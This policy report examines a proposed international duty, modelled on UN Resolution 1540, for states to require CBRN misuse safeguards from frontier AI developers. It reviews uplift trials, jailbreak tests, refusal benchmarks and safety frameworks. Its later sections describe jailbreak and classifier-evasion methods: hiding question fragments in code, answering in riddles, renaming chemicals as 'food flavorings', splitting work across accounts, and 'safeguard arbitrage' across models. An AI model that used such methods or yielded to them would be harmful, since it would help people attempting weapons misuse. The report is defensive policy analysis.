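# Requiring states to impose misuse safeguards on frontier AI developers

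## What would a duty on states to impose AI misuse safeguards be?

A duty on states to impose AI misuse safeguards is a proposed rule of international law. It would require every government to pass and enforce laws that make developers of the most capable AI models protect those models against people who want help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A misuse safeguard is any measure a developer takes to make it harder for someone to use a model to help cause serious harm.

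International law would require each state to impose safeguards on developers through its own national law. A company that ignored the required safeguards would break that national law and answer to a national regulator or court. A state that never passed such a law, or passed one but did not enforce it, would breach its international obligation, even if every company on its territory had used the safeguards anyway.

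The model for this arrangement is the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004), which obliges all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors, meaning individuals or entities acting without a state's lawful authority. Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* traces it to a 2003 speech in which President George W. Bush told the General Assembly that the United States would ask the Council to criminalise such proliferation. The five permanent members debated an American draft for months before opening the discussion to others. The drafters meant to close gaps in the existing law on these weapons, which rested largely on treaties between governments.

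### The developers, their models and the safeguards

The duty would bind states first and, through them, frontier developers, the companies or other bodies that train AI models at or near the highest level of general capability. Each law that regulates these developers sets its own numerical test for who counts as one. Training produces model weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Kolja Brockmann, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes the weights as essentially the model's knowledge. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it.

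A developer that keeps a model's weights private can sell API access, which lets customers' software use the model through the developer's servers. The developer can then screen or refuse each request. A developer that publishes the weights, making the model "open-weight", gives up that control.

Many developers also offer fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a customer's data, which can change the model's behaviour, including its refusals. Hyuk Kim's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an article on the difficulties that AI creates for Resolution 1540, gives an example of how little retraining can require. Researchers retrained a surveillance model, originally trained on ordinary daytime images, for night-time use with infrared images alone, without the original dataset. Kim concludes that a buyer's declared end use is a weak guide to risk when the buyer can retrain the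 product. Similarly, an identity check is a weak guide to risk when the customer can then fine-tune away a chatbot's refusals.

Developers use refusal training to make a model decline harmful requests. They also add classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests or answers and block or flag dangerous ones. Developers most need to prevent a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across most harmful requests in a field.

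Customer verification means checking who customers are before giving them access and, for sensitive uses, also checking why they need it. This makes possible trusted access programmes, which give vetted users, such as vaccine laboratories, a model with fewer restrictions.

In pre-deployment testing, the developer or an outside body tests a model's dangerous capabilities and its safeguards before release. Testers try to measure uplift, which is how much more successful a person is at a harmful task with the model than with other available tools.

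### How Resolution 1540 binds states and, through them, private actors

The Council adopted the resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to impose binding measures in response to threats to peace. Each of the first three operative paragraphs begins with "Decides", which marks it as binding. Further down, the Council only "calls upon" states to draw up control lists and "invites" richer ones to help the rest. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* accordingly treats the resolution as placing binding obligations on all states to legislate.

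Paragraph 1 concerns the government's own conduct. States must not give any form of support to non-state actors that attempt to develop, acquire, make, possess, transport, transfer or use the weapons or their means of delivery. A ministry would violate this duty if it ran an AI model for a militia's chemical weapons programme, but probably not if it left a private developer unregulated, since a failure to regulate is hard to describe as support.

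The second step, in paragraph 2, requires states to adopt and enforce laws that prohibit any non-state actor from engaging in those activities, or from attempting, assisting or financing them. These laws already cover a person who develops a nerve agent with a chatbot's help, whether or not the statute mentions AI. They apply less clearly to the chatbot's developer. The word "assist" could be stretched to cover a company whose model supplied the missing step, but the Council left the details to national procedures, and criminal law on complicity usually requires knowledge or intent, which a company serving very large numbers of strangers will seldom have.

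Paragraph 3 works differently. States must "take and enforce effective measures to establish domestic controls" against proliferation, including controls over what the resolution calls related materials. Four sub-paragraphs spell this out:

- (a) measures to account for and secure such items in production, use, storage or transport;
- (b) physical protection;
- (c) border controls and law enforcement against illicit trafficking and brokering;
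- (d) export and trans-shipment controls, including end-user controls, with criminal or civil penalties for violations.

These controls fall mostly on those who intend no harm, such as a university with a pathogen collection or a manufacturer of laboratory equipment. They must keep records, secure their stores and check who their buyers are, because somebody else might misuse what they hold. A frontier developer is in much the same position, so paragraph 3 is the closest model for a safeguards duty.

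The four sub-paragraphs cover only some AI misuse safeguards. Securing items under (a) corresponds to guarding model weights against theft, and end-user controls under (d) resemble customer verification. Marelli (2024), introducing the journal issue that carried Kim's article, also singles out (d) as the place where emerging technologies bear on the resolution. A new duty would have to add refusal training and pre-deployment testing, because none of the sub-paragraphs covers how an item responds when a stranger uses it or what its maker must find out before putting it on the market.

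It would also have to add a category of weapon. The operative paragraphs cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, while radioactive sources appear only in the preamble, in a reference to an existing code of conduct. Paragraph 3 repeatedly uses the phrase "appropriate effective", which leaves each state to choose its own measures. This made a single text workable for every government, but also means that two states with very different laws can both claim to comply.

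### Does the resolution already reach AI models?

The answer depends mainly on the definition of "related materials". It includes technology as well as materials and equipment, but only items that meet two conditions. The item must be one that "could be used" for the design, development, production or use of the weapons or their means of delivery. It must also be "covered by relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements" or appear on a national control list of goods and technology that exporters may not ship without a licence.

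Suppose a state has put a type of fermenter, a vessel for growing microorganisms, on its control list. According to SIPRI (2025), export control authorities routinely handle dual-use biological equipment of this kind, along with pathogens, toxins and related technology and software. The fermenter satisfies both conditions, so paragraph 3 applies to it. The state must make sure that the holder accounts for it and secures it, and must control its export. Before granting an export licence, the authority will typically weigh the item's weapons potential, destination, stated end use and end user, the four factors Kim lists.

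Controls on equipment can extend to software. Under the two usual tests, as Brockmann sets them out, software is covered if its maker has "specially designed or modified" it for the development, production or use of a listed item, and technical information is covered if it is "required" for the item to reach its controlled level of performance. In Kim's example of AI that meets the standard, an engineer uses ordinary anomaly-detection techniques to write a program that recognises faults in production equipment for controlled materials. The techniques have many civilian uses, but the program is a technology transfer concern because of the equipment it serves.

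A general-purpose chatbot that drafts letters and corrects code could also, if its safeguards failed, help someone whose bacterial culture keeps dying. It fails both of Brockmann's tests, because nobody designed it for the fermenter and the fermenter performs to specification without it. Kim similarly concludes that AI alone is not usually a controlled item and comes under control only where it converges with items that are. Publishing the model's weights adds a further obstacle, because export controls generally exempt software and information in the public domain. The state therefore has no duty under the sub-paragraphs of paragraph 3 to control the chatbot, even though it may be as useful to a would-be attacker as the fermenter is.

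Many states narrow this gap with catch-all controls, which apply to unlisted goods based on where they are going. SIPRI points out that these already cover transfers of AI models destined for use in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, so AI does not escape non-proliferation law altogether. But a catch-all control applies to a particular transfer with a weapons purpose. It does not require a developer to build filters against customers whose purposes it cannot see, and because it is an export rule, it is of little use against a customer in the developer's own country.

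A state could also bring frontier models within the definition unilaterally, by adding them to its national control list. Kim's account of an American attempt suggests that such entries are easy to get wrong. In 2020 the US government announced an interim rule on software for analysing geospatial images, and one of its criteria was the use of a deep convolutional neural network to detect objects. Companies, including ride-hailing services, objected that this merely described a widely used technique for classifying images. A list entry based on measured capability might avoid that mistake, but it would still trigger controls designed for items that are transferred. With API access, the model stays on the developer's server and users receive only its answers, so a government could license every export of the weights without regulating what the model tells its users.

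A broader reading relies on the word "including" in paragraph 3. If controls over related materials are only one example of the "domestic controls" that states must establish, then a state that knows of a serious route to biological weapons through AI might already have to act on it. The wording permits this argument but is a weak basis for a specific obligation, because three of the four sub-paragraphs refer back to "such items" and the text does not specify which safeguards a state should require.

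Legal writers have mostly focused instead on the resolution's term "means of delivery". Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, considers that an autonomous AI system designed to deliver the weapons would qualify, but that dual-use AI seems not to. Beatrice Nicolini, in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, argues that AI is not a means of delivery, because it improves delivery systems without being one. The definition covers missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems "specially designed" to deliver the weapons, so Punzi is probably right that a purpose-built drone would qualify, and Nicolini that software by itself would not. Neither view would cover a chatbot, because a chatbot doesn't deliver weapons.

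Nicolini also denies that AI can be a related material, arguing that states have always understood the category to mean things like precursors, toxins and specialised equipment. That goes too far, because the definition names technology and existing controls would cover Kim's fault-detection program. The listing condition better explains why general-purpose models fall outside the category.

### Bans, promises and direct regulation

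Several other proposals sound similar but would have different effects. *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that, at the Security Council's meeting of 23 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons. Such a ban is directed at the person who misuses the model, whereas a safeguards duty is directed at the supplier and applies before anyone attempts misuse. For non-state actors, the ban would add little to paragraph 2, which already requires laws against developing such weapons by any method.

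*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a different kind of ban. Its draft Article I would commit the parties not to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence by any means, and would deny non-parties access to certain AI infrastructure. A safeguards duty would let developers keep selling their models with protections attached, and would bind every state, whether or not it joined a treaty.

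A company's voluntary promise lacks both steps. Frontier developers publish safety frameworks in which they state which capabilities they treat as dangerous and what they will do when a model reaches them. A company can rewrite its own framework, and no government is at fault if it does. A law that binds companies directly, such as the EU AI Act or California's SB 53, has the second step without the first. It binds only the developers within the legislature's reach and leaves governments elsewhere free to require nothing. The international duty would oblige every state to have such a law, and a state that had already passed one could cite it as part of its compliance.

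### Proposals to extend Resolution 1540 to AI

Few papers link the resolution to AI, and those that do propose either less than a safeguards duty or something separate from one. Punzi wants the Council to widen the resolution's scope to explicitly include AI's influence on the development and spread of weapons of mass destruction, with guidelines to help states carry out the new provisions. She notes that the Council expressed grave concern, in resolutions of 2016 and 2022, about the use of rapid scientific advances for proliferation. Her five-page paper offers no draft wording, and much of its discussion of generative AI is about propaganda and disinformation, which developer safeguards against CBRN misuse would not address.

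Nicolini is more specific and sets out two routes. The Council could amend the resolution's definitions to include AI, require national laws on AI-enabled weapons, add reporting on private AI development that bears on national security, and broaden the mandate of the committee that monitors implementation. This would build on obligations that states already understand, but she expects resistance from technologically advanced states and sees a risk of stretching the original mandate too far. Alternatively, the Council could adopt a separate resolution on emerging technologies, which might take years to negotiate. She also recommends mandatory risk assessments and frameworks for the safe release of advanced systems, which comes close to pre-deployment testing. But her main concern is drones and other AI-enabled weapons, and she expressly sets aside how AI might help someone make nuclear, chemical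 or biological weapons.

Kim proposes no amendment but raises a problem for any form of customer verification. If risk is judged mainly by who the end user is, governments will have to agree on which users are dangerous, and they often disagree about users other than well-known terrorist organisations. Refusing a customer may then look like a judgement on the customer's country, which would draw a resolution about non-state actors into rivalry between states. In the 2004 debates, some governments expressed a related fear that the Council could use coercive measures against states themselves. Kim therefore asks for a common understanding of how to tell non-state actors from state actors before controls are tightened.

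Others would leave the resolution's text unchanged. *UNSCR 1540*, from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), presents a paper that acknowledges the threat from AI and calls for robust and universal implementation of the existing resolution. The UN Security Council took this approach in 2009 with Resolution 1887, which reaffirmed the need for full implementation and kept the original definitions. Better implementation would tighten controls on the pathogens and equipment that an attacker needs even with a chatbot's help. It would not lead to safeguards on the chatbot, because the sub-paragraphs being implemented do not cover chatbots.

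As of late November 2026, no published draft of a Security Council resolution appears to contain a clause on developers' safeguards. The Council's members have kept to general language. France, Denmark, Greece and Slovenia issued a joint statement on AI on 31 December 2025, but it takes no direct position on AI governance, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. Even a presidential statement on terrorism, which lacks the force of a resolution, involved reportedly tense talks in September 2026 over its references to new technology, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

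On 24 November, Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking for the basic elements of such a duty. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he urged the Council to work towards common baselines for frontier AI systems, shared methods of evaluating risk and accountability for the companies that build those systems. The nearest UN draft, a General Assembly text on non-military AI, would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together for discussion. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the draft passed in committee on 25 November by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the European Union.

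## Why require safeguards that some developers already use?

Several frontier developers already train their models to refuse weapons questions and screen requests with classifiers, though no treaty obliges them to. Anyone who proposes an international duty therefore has to explain what a legal requirement would add. Supporters argue that AI models can help people build weapons and that safeguards reduce that help, but that developers apply safeguards unevenly when the choice is theirs. A malicious user can go to whichever model is easiest to misuse, so one careful company cannot protect the public alone. Only a minimum standard that applies in every state, they conclude, would keep such a user from finding a model without adequate safeguards.

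There is good evidence that safeguards are uneven across developers, but the evidence on how much models help with misuse is mixed. Unevenness alone is also not enough to justify a rule for every state.

### How much models help

The largest public trial in a working laboratory found no clear benefit from LLM assistance. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a scientist builds a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had no protocols and had to find out for themselves which materials they needed.

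About half of the trial's participants had only the internet. The others also had the leading models of the time: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 series, and OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.5. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available in the last weeks. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured what they could contribute without a major safeguard.

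The main test was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within chance. But so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They later calculated that, at the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

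Their other measurements lean towards a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the rest, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no effect and a benefit large enough to matter to a government.

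Novices gain much more when the work stays on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tests in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study by Scale AI, SecureBio and academic partners. The group with AI could use several models at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. Their accuracy was over 17%, compared with about 5% for novices who had only the internet. The study's headline figure of 4.16 times (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is a ratio of odds, and the ratio of the accuracies is closer to 3.5.

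On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices using AI models scored 0.277, while experts scored 0.222. This comparison somewhat overstates the novices' performance, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. On one design task, the models gave no advantage. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, and they suspect that this removed the literature search where a model would have helped most.

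The two studies used models of roughly the same generation and do not contradict each other. A novice with a chatbot can find and understand far more than before, but growing cells and assembling DNA also take hands-on skill and a trained eye. Consistent with this, participants in both arms of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Both studies tested only biology, so they provide little evidence about chemical weapons and none about nuclear or radiological ones.

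Both sets of models are also more than a year old, and the public evidence on newer ones comes mainly from developers. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on stronger safeguards because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop such weapons. The company now has one threshold for help with making known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for novel ones (CB-2). It treats Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

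Anthropic reached the same verdict in its card for *Claude Fable 5*, which also covers the related Mythos 5, but called the judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It thinks the smaller Sonnet 5 would give limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons.

Other companies use their own scales. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI rates GPT-5.5 as "High" in biological and chemical capability, while Google DeepMind places Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level for CBRN weapons. Gemini 3 Pro did reach an alert threshold, and Google DeepMind took precautions with both models.

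These ratings are weaker evidence than a trial because failing to rule out uplift is different from measuring it, and outsiders can check only part of the reasoning. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence for a later model, highlights how much Anthropic's finding depends on evaluations that require a lot of human work. Still, developers have commercial reasons to find their models harmless, so an admission that a model may help an attacker deserves some weight. The claim that models can help is reasonably well supported for biology, but nobody has shown how much a 2026 model helps in a real laboratory.

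### What safeguards achieve, and how unevenly

Neither of the studies of novices compared the same model with and without safeguards. Zhang and colleagues come closest, reporting that 89.6% of the participants who used models gave no indication of difficulty in overcoming the safeguards. They conclude that current protections barely hinder misuse. That conclusion is stronger than the figure supports, because the figure comes from automated analysis of what participants wrote, and a participant who met a refusal but did not mention it counts as having had no difficulty. The questions were also test problems in dual-use biology, and a developer might reasonably let a model answer some of them for any user.

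A test from July 2026 gives better evidence that safeguards can work. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried 1,500 ways of defeating the safeguards on four companies' flagship models, using requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives and cyberattacks. They counted a method as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of these fields. They found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but many for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

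The average cost of finding a universal jailbreak differed by more than a hundredfold between the models. For the two weaker ones, it ranged from under a hundred dollars to a few hundred. For the two stronger ones, the figure is a statistical lower bound because no attempt succeeded. FAR.AI also left out the more elaborate attacks, so the good results show resistance only to common methods.

Some of the failures also concern harms other than weapons of mass destruction. In biology, experts found ten universal jailbreaks for the earlier Grok 4.3 but none for Grok 4.5, though the newer model did no better in the other fields. A single score for a company can therefore hide how well its safeguards work in the field that matters most.

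Marshall and colleagues, at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested something simpler: whether a model answers a dangerous question when a user just asks it. Fifteen specialists wrote the 542 questions in their BioTIER benchmark, which fall into three groups:

- 249 questions on the most dangerous topics, which a model should refuse for general users;
- 149 on research that has legitimate uses but also serious potential for misuse, which a model should refuse for the general public but answer for verified researchers;
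- 144 on harmless biology, including some that touch on dangerous subjects without asking for anything dangerous, which a model should always answer.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports results for 52 models from 10 developers. Refusal rates on the first two groups of questions ranged from under 10% to almost 100%. That range overstates the practical danger, because many of the permissive models were old or small and may have had little useful information to give an attacker. It is more worrying that even the most cautious open-weight model refused less than half of the questions. SecureBio estimates that the most capable closed models are only about four months ahead of the open-weight ones.

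The two tests measure different protections, and a developer can improve one without the other. While SecureBio was finishing its study, Google added refusals for API customers of Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the model's refusals of dangerous questions rose by almost 30%. FAR.AI still found universal jailbreaks for the model in July.

Strong safeguards would be hard to justify if they also blocked ordinary science. SecureBio found that almost every model answered almost every harmless question, and the lowest score was 75%. Most of the wrong refusals involved questions close to the line between safe and dangerous. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer of another model, reports that its model answered 97.2% of the harmless questions, against 97.7% to 100% for the models the developer chose for comparison. The report cautions that a high refusal rate does not show how much harm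 is done by turning away legitimate biologists. That harm falls mainly on people with questions from the middle group, such as a virologist whom the developer has no way to recognise.

Developers have also differed in how hard they look for danger. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven developers and found that only Anthropic had reported a trial with human participants. In that small trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with a version of Claude without safeguards. A company that never runs such a trial may sincerely believe that its model needs little protection.

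### Promises that change

A government can't assume that a developer will keep its current safeguards next year unless something holds the developer to them. For now, that is mainly the developer's own safety framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so many of the gaps reflect companies' choices rather than limits in know-how. The scores cover only the documents, though, and a company may do more or less than it writes down.

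Some of the documents became weaker while Stelling and colleagues were studying them. In February 2025 xAI committed to outside testing of its safeguards. By August it had removed that commitment and changed "would" to "may" in several places. Google DeepMind added a provision to the third version of its document that lets it justify releasing a model on the grounds that the model adds little to the risk competitors' models already pose.

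The best-known change came in February 2026, when Anthropic published version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its commitment to pause on its own if it lacked adequate safeguards. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic, unlike the other two companies, explained its reasons at length. The explanation helps outsiders judge the decision, but the change shows that the highest-scoring company of the twelve could withdraw a central promise without breaking any rule. Anthropic's protections against misuse did not collapse as a result. Five months later, Claude Fable 5 was one of the two models that resisted every attack in FAR.AI's tests.

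Developers' safeguards can change without any new document. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 refused fewer dangerous questions over the three months in which Gemini 3.1 Pro became stricter, while Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed.

Several of the frameworks also make one company's precautions depend on another's, which is a direct reason for a common rule. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" make a threat possible. The Anthropic policy that Stelling and colleagues scored allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones, on the ground that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. The company promised to press the US government to regulate in that case. If each company measures itself against the others, one company's lower standard gives the rest a reason to lower theirs. A legal minimum would limit how far standards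 could fall in this way.

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), James Zhang notes that it remains unclear whether companies would keep their framework commitments under pressure.

### Going to the weakest model

Suppose several models can provide technical help of the quality someone needs. That person only has to defeat the safeguards on whichever model is easiest to misuse. Making the best-protected model ten times harder to misuse therefore doesn't make the person's task any harder, and improving the weakest model's safeguards helps only until the next weakest model becomes the easiest option. This is why Timm and colleagues warn that a terrorist whom one model refuses could shop around for another.

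An attacker may also collect from several models what no single one would give, which Marshall and colleagues call "safeguard arbitrage." Two developers might each refuse most dangerous questions, but if they refuse different ones, an attacker could use one model to answer what the other refuses. To prevent this, developers need both strong safeguards and rough agreement on what is dangerous. They can agree more easily with a common standard than with a dozen private ones.

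The argument applies only to models capable enough to help with misuse. A permissive chatbot from 2022 does not undo the safeguards on a frontier model, because it cannot answer the hard questions. A leading developer that protects its newest model therefore delays the spread of that model's most dangerous abilities until less careful developers catch up. SecureBio estimates this delay at about four months for open-weight models, while James Zhang cites an estimate of six months to a year from the research institute Epoch AI. Voluntary safeguards have some value during that period, even if no other developer adopts them.

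The delay may be shorter in biology. James Zhang reports a test that OpenAI ran in August 2025 before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss-120b model. On questions about hands-on biological knowledge and troubleshooting, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, then OpenAI's frontier closed model. Two open-weight models from Chinese companies, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, scored about the same.

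That result matters for the final step of the argument, which is that a common minimum should bind every state. FAR.AI's comparison cannot support this step, because all four models come from American companies, and Congress could remove the differences between them with one statute, without any other government's agreement. The international case depends on capable models from elsewhere. If a developer in China can match an American one on the relevant questions, an attacker could use the Chinese model when only the United States has a statute, or the American model when only China has one.

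Universal membership matters even though few states host a frontier developer now, because a rule that covered only those states would give companies a reason to move or set up a subsidiary in a state without one. Resolution 1540 binds all states for a similar reason, since traffickers in weapons materials can look for the country with the weakest controls.

Even a universal minimum could not fully close the gap, because nobody can recall weights that are already public. The duty could at best stop future models from widening the gap, and only if it covered published weights as well as filters on a company's servers.

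Companies could also agree on a minimum standard without a law. FAR.AI has drafted the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0, under which a model should withstand a defined set of widely available attacks when users ask for help with CBRN weapons, explosives or cyberattacks. According to the standard, a model that fails lacks protections that other developers already use and have described publicly, though a model that passes may still be insecure. Marshall and colleagues likewise suggest that developers could independently adopt their benchmark as a baseline.

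Two large companies already meet this standard, which helps the case for a legal duty because a government would be requiring only what has proved achievable. It is less clear why other developers have not followed, since the methods are public and companies the size of Google and xAI are unlikely to be unaware of them. Publicity may yet persuade them, as Grok's biological safeguards and Gemini's refusals improved without a statute. But SecureBio recorded declines in the same period, and no regulator had the power to reverse them.

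### The case against a requirement

Opponents can point to the laboratory trial, in which only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks, with or without AI, even though they were given a fully equipped laboratory and the materials. A real attacker would first have to obtain both. If a lack of laboratory skill and materials stops most people, governments might achieve more by tightening controls on pathogens and equipment, the approach the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation favours, than by regulating chatbot responses.

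This is a serious objection to any claim that chatbots have put biological weapons within everyone's reach, but it is less persuasive as a reason to do nothing about safeguards. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as the worst case, since newer models and more practised users may do better. The skill barrier in their trial was also uneven. More than half of the novices without AI learned to keep cells alive, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because scientists usually learn it from a mentor. Novices are also not the only concern. Anthropic's warning about Mythos 5 concerned well-resourced groups, which can hire people with the practical skill that the novices lacked.

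The size of the possible harm matters too. If a model raises the chance of a successful attack only slightly, but the attack could start a pandemic, a government may reasonably require a safeguard that imposes little burden. But this reasoning can justify almost any precaution if the imagined disaster is large enough. It works better for a narrow duty, such as refusing the questions in BioTIER's most dangerous group, than for broad restrictions on biology.

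A more practical objection is that rules may entrench poor practice. Zhang and colleagues observed that refusals often worked less well than plausible but wrong answers, because a determined user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. They did not test this in a controlled comparison, and a model that deliberately misleads people would create other problems, above all for honest researchers. But if they are right, a law requiring a certain refusal rate would oblige every developer to use the less effective method.

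Existing tests would also make poor permanent law. BioTIER covers only biology questions in English and does not yet measure resistance to jailbreaks. FAR.AI expects to revise its standard as attackers and defenders develop new methods, whereas the Security Council has kept the definitions in Resolution 1540 since 2004. A resolution that named a particular benchmark or filter would probably be out of date before most states had passed a law to implement it. This is a strong argument against writing technical detail into the resolution, but the resolution could oblige states to require effective safeguards and leave the detail to national regulators, who can change it.

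A legal minimum can also lead developers with stronger safeguards to weaken them. The leading developers now do more than FAR.AI's standard requires, partly by their own choice. Once a regulator has declared a lower level sufficient, a company under commercial pressure could cut its safeguards to that level and still comply. The clauses on competitors in the safety frameworks suggest that some would at least consider it. The duty would therefore have to rise with the best current practice, or it might protect the public from the worst developers while letting the better ones do less.

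## What could the law require of refusal training and filters?

A legal minimum has to describe something a regulator can check. This is difficult for refusal training and filters, because developers protect a model in several layers and no layer is reliable alone. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse, run classifiers over requests and answers, and monitor accounts for suspicious patterns.

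The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) is the most detailed public list of these methods for biology. The Forum is an industry body of frontier developers, and only two of the methods it lists, refusal training and automated monitoring of inputs and outputs, appear in all its members' safety frameworks. The Forum does not recommend a best combination because researchers are still working out how to measure each method's resistance to new attacks.

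### What each layer stops and misses

Before training a model, a developer can use keyword filters or classifiers to remove documents about weapons, such as detailed methods for altering pathogens, from the training data. A model that never learned a method cannot easily reveal it, however cleverly a user asks. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that a model may infer dangerous knowledge from harmless material, and a model with a search tool may look up what its developer removed. Filtering can also damage useful science, because knowledge of pathogens helps vaccine researchers as well as attackers. A developer can instead try to remove selected knowledge from a trained model, which is called unlearning, but users who can fine-tune the model may restore that knowledge with a small dataset.

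Refusal training changes how a model responds without removing its dangerous knowledge. The developer trains the model on examples of dangerous requests paired with suitable refusals, then rewards the kinds of answer that human raters prefer. Adversarial training adds requests designed to trick the model, so that the model learns to resist them. For biology refusals, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's flagship model, scored 0.998 for safety on the most severe requests and 0.970 on dual-use ones. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.943 and 0.911.

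OpenAI's figures show that Astra handles harmful biology requests more safely, but its score for answering harmless biology questions fell from 0.989 to 0.978. The biology figures therefore don't support the claim in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra also refuses fewer harmless requests. Refusal training also remains vulnerable to jailbreaks and fine-tuning, because the model retains the harmful knowledge and an attacker can recover it.

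Classifiers provide a check that does not depend on the model's own behaviour. Anthropic first used one classifier for requests and another for answers, and attackers found ways around both. Some scattered the parts of a dangerous question through a long piece of code and told the model to reassemble them. Others told the model to answer in riddles, or to call chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer looked innocent on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's solution, an "exchange classifier" that evaluates the answer together with the request while the model is still writing.

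The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computing than the two it replaced. To reduce this, Anthropic added a first stage called a probe, which does a very small calculation on the signals already passing through the model. The probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block. This used about one-fortieth as much computing as the single exchange classifier. Anthropic ran the new system in the background for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, compared with the 0.38% the company had reported for its first published design.

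Hired attackers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system. They found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions at least half as fully as an unprotected model would. No attack got it to answer all eight. These are strong results, but they come from the company that sells the model, and skilled testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an earlier two-stage version, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

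Even a successful attack can leave the attacker with a weaker model. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two disguising methods to Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The difference suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

OpenAI uses a similar arrangement. A fast classifier flags conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A second model, trained to reason about safety, then sorts answers by threat category, if any applies, and blocks those that are high-risk. The system also blocks some dual-use help that the model itself might give, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus, unless the user has been approved for wider access.

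Classifiers work less well when the danger is not visible in the words. A user can split a project into harmless-looking steps or spread it over several accounts. The hazard may also lie in biological data, such as a genetic sequence, attached to a harmlessly worded request. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of models and the software that runs them as agents, and found that frontier models failed to recognise many concealed threats. Agents that could reason about the biological details sometimes found dangers that simpler filters missed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) adds that an agent and a specialised biology program may together have abilities that neither shows when tested separately.

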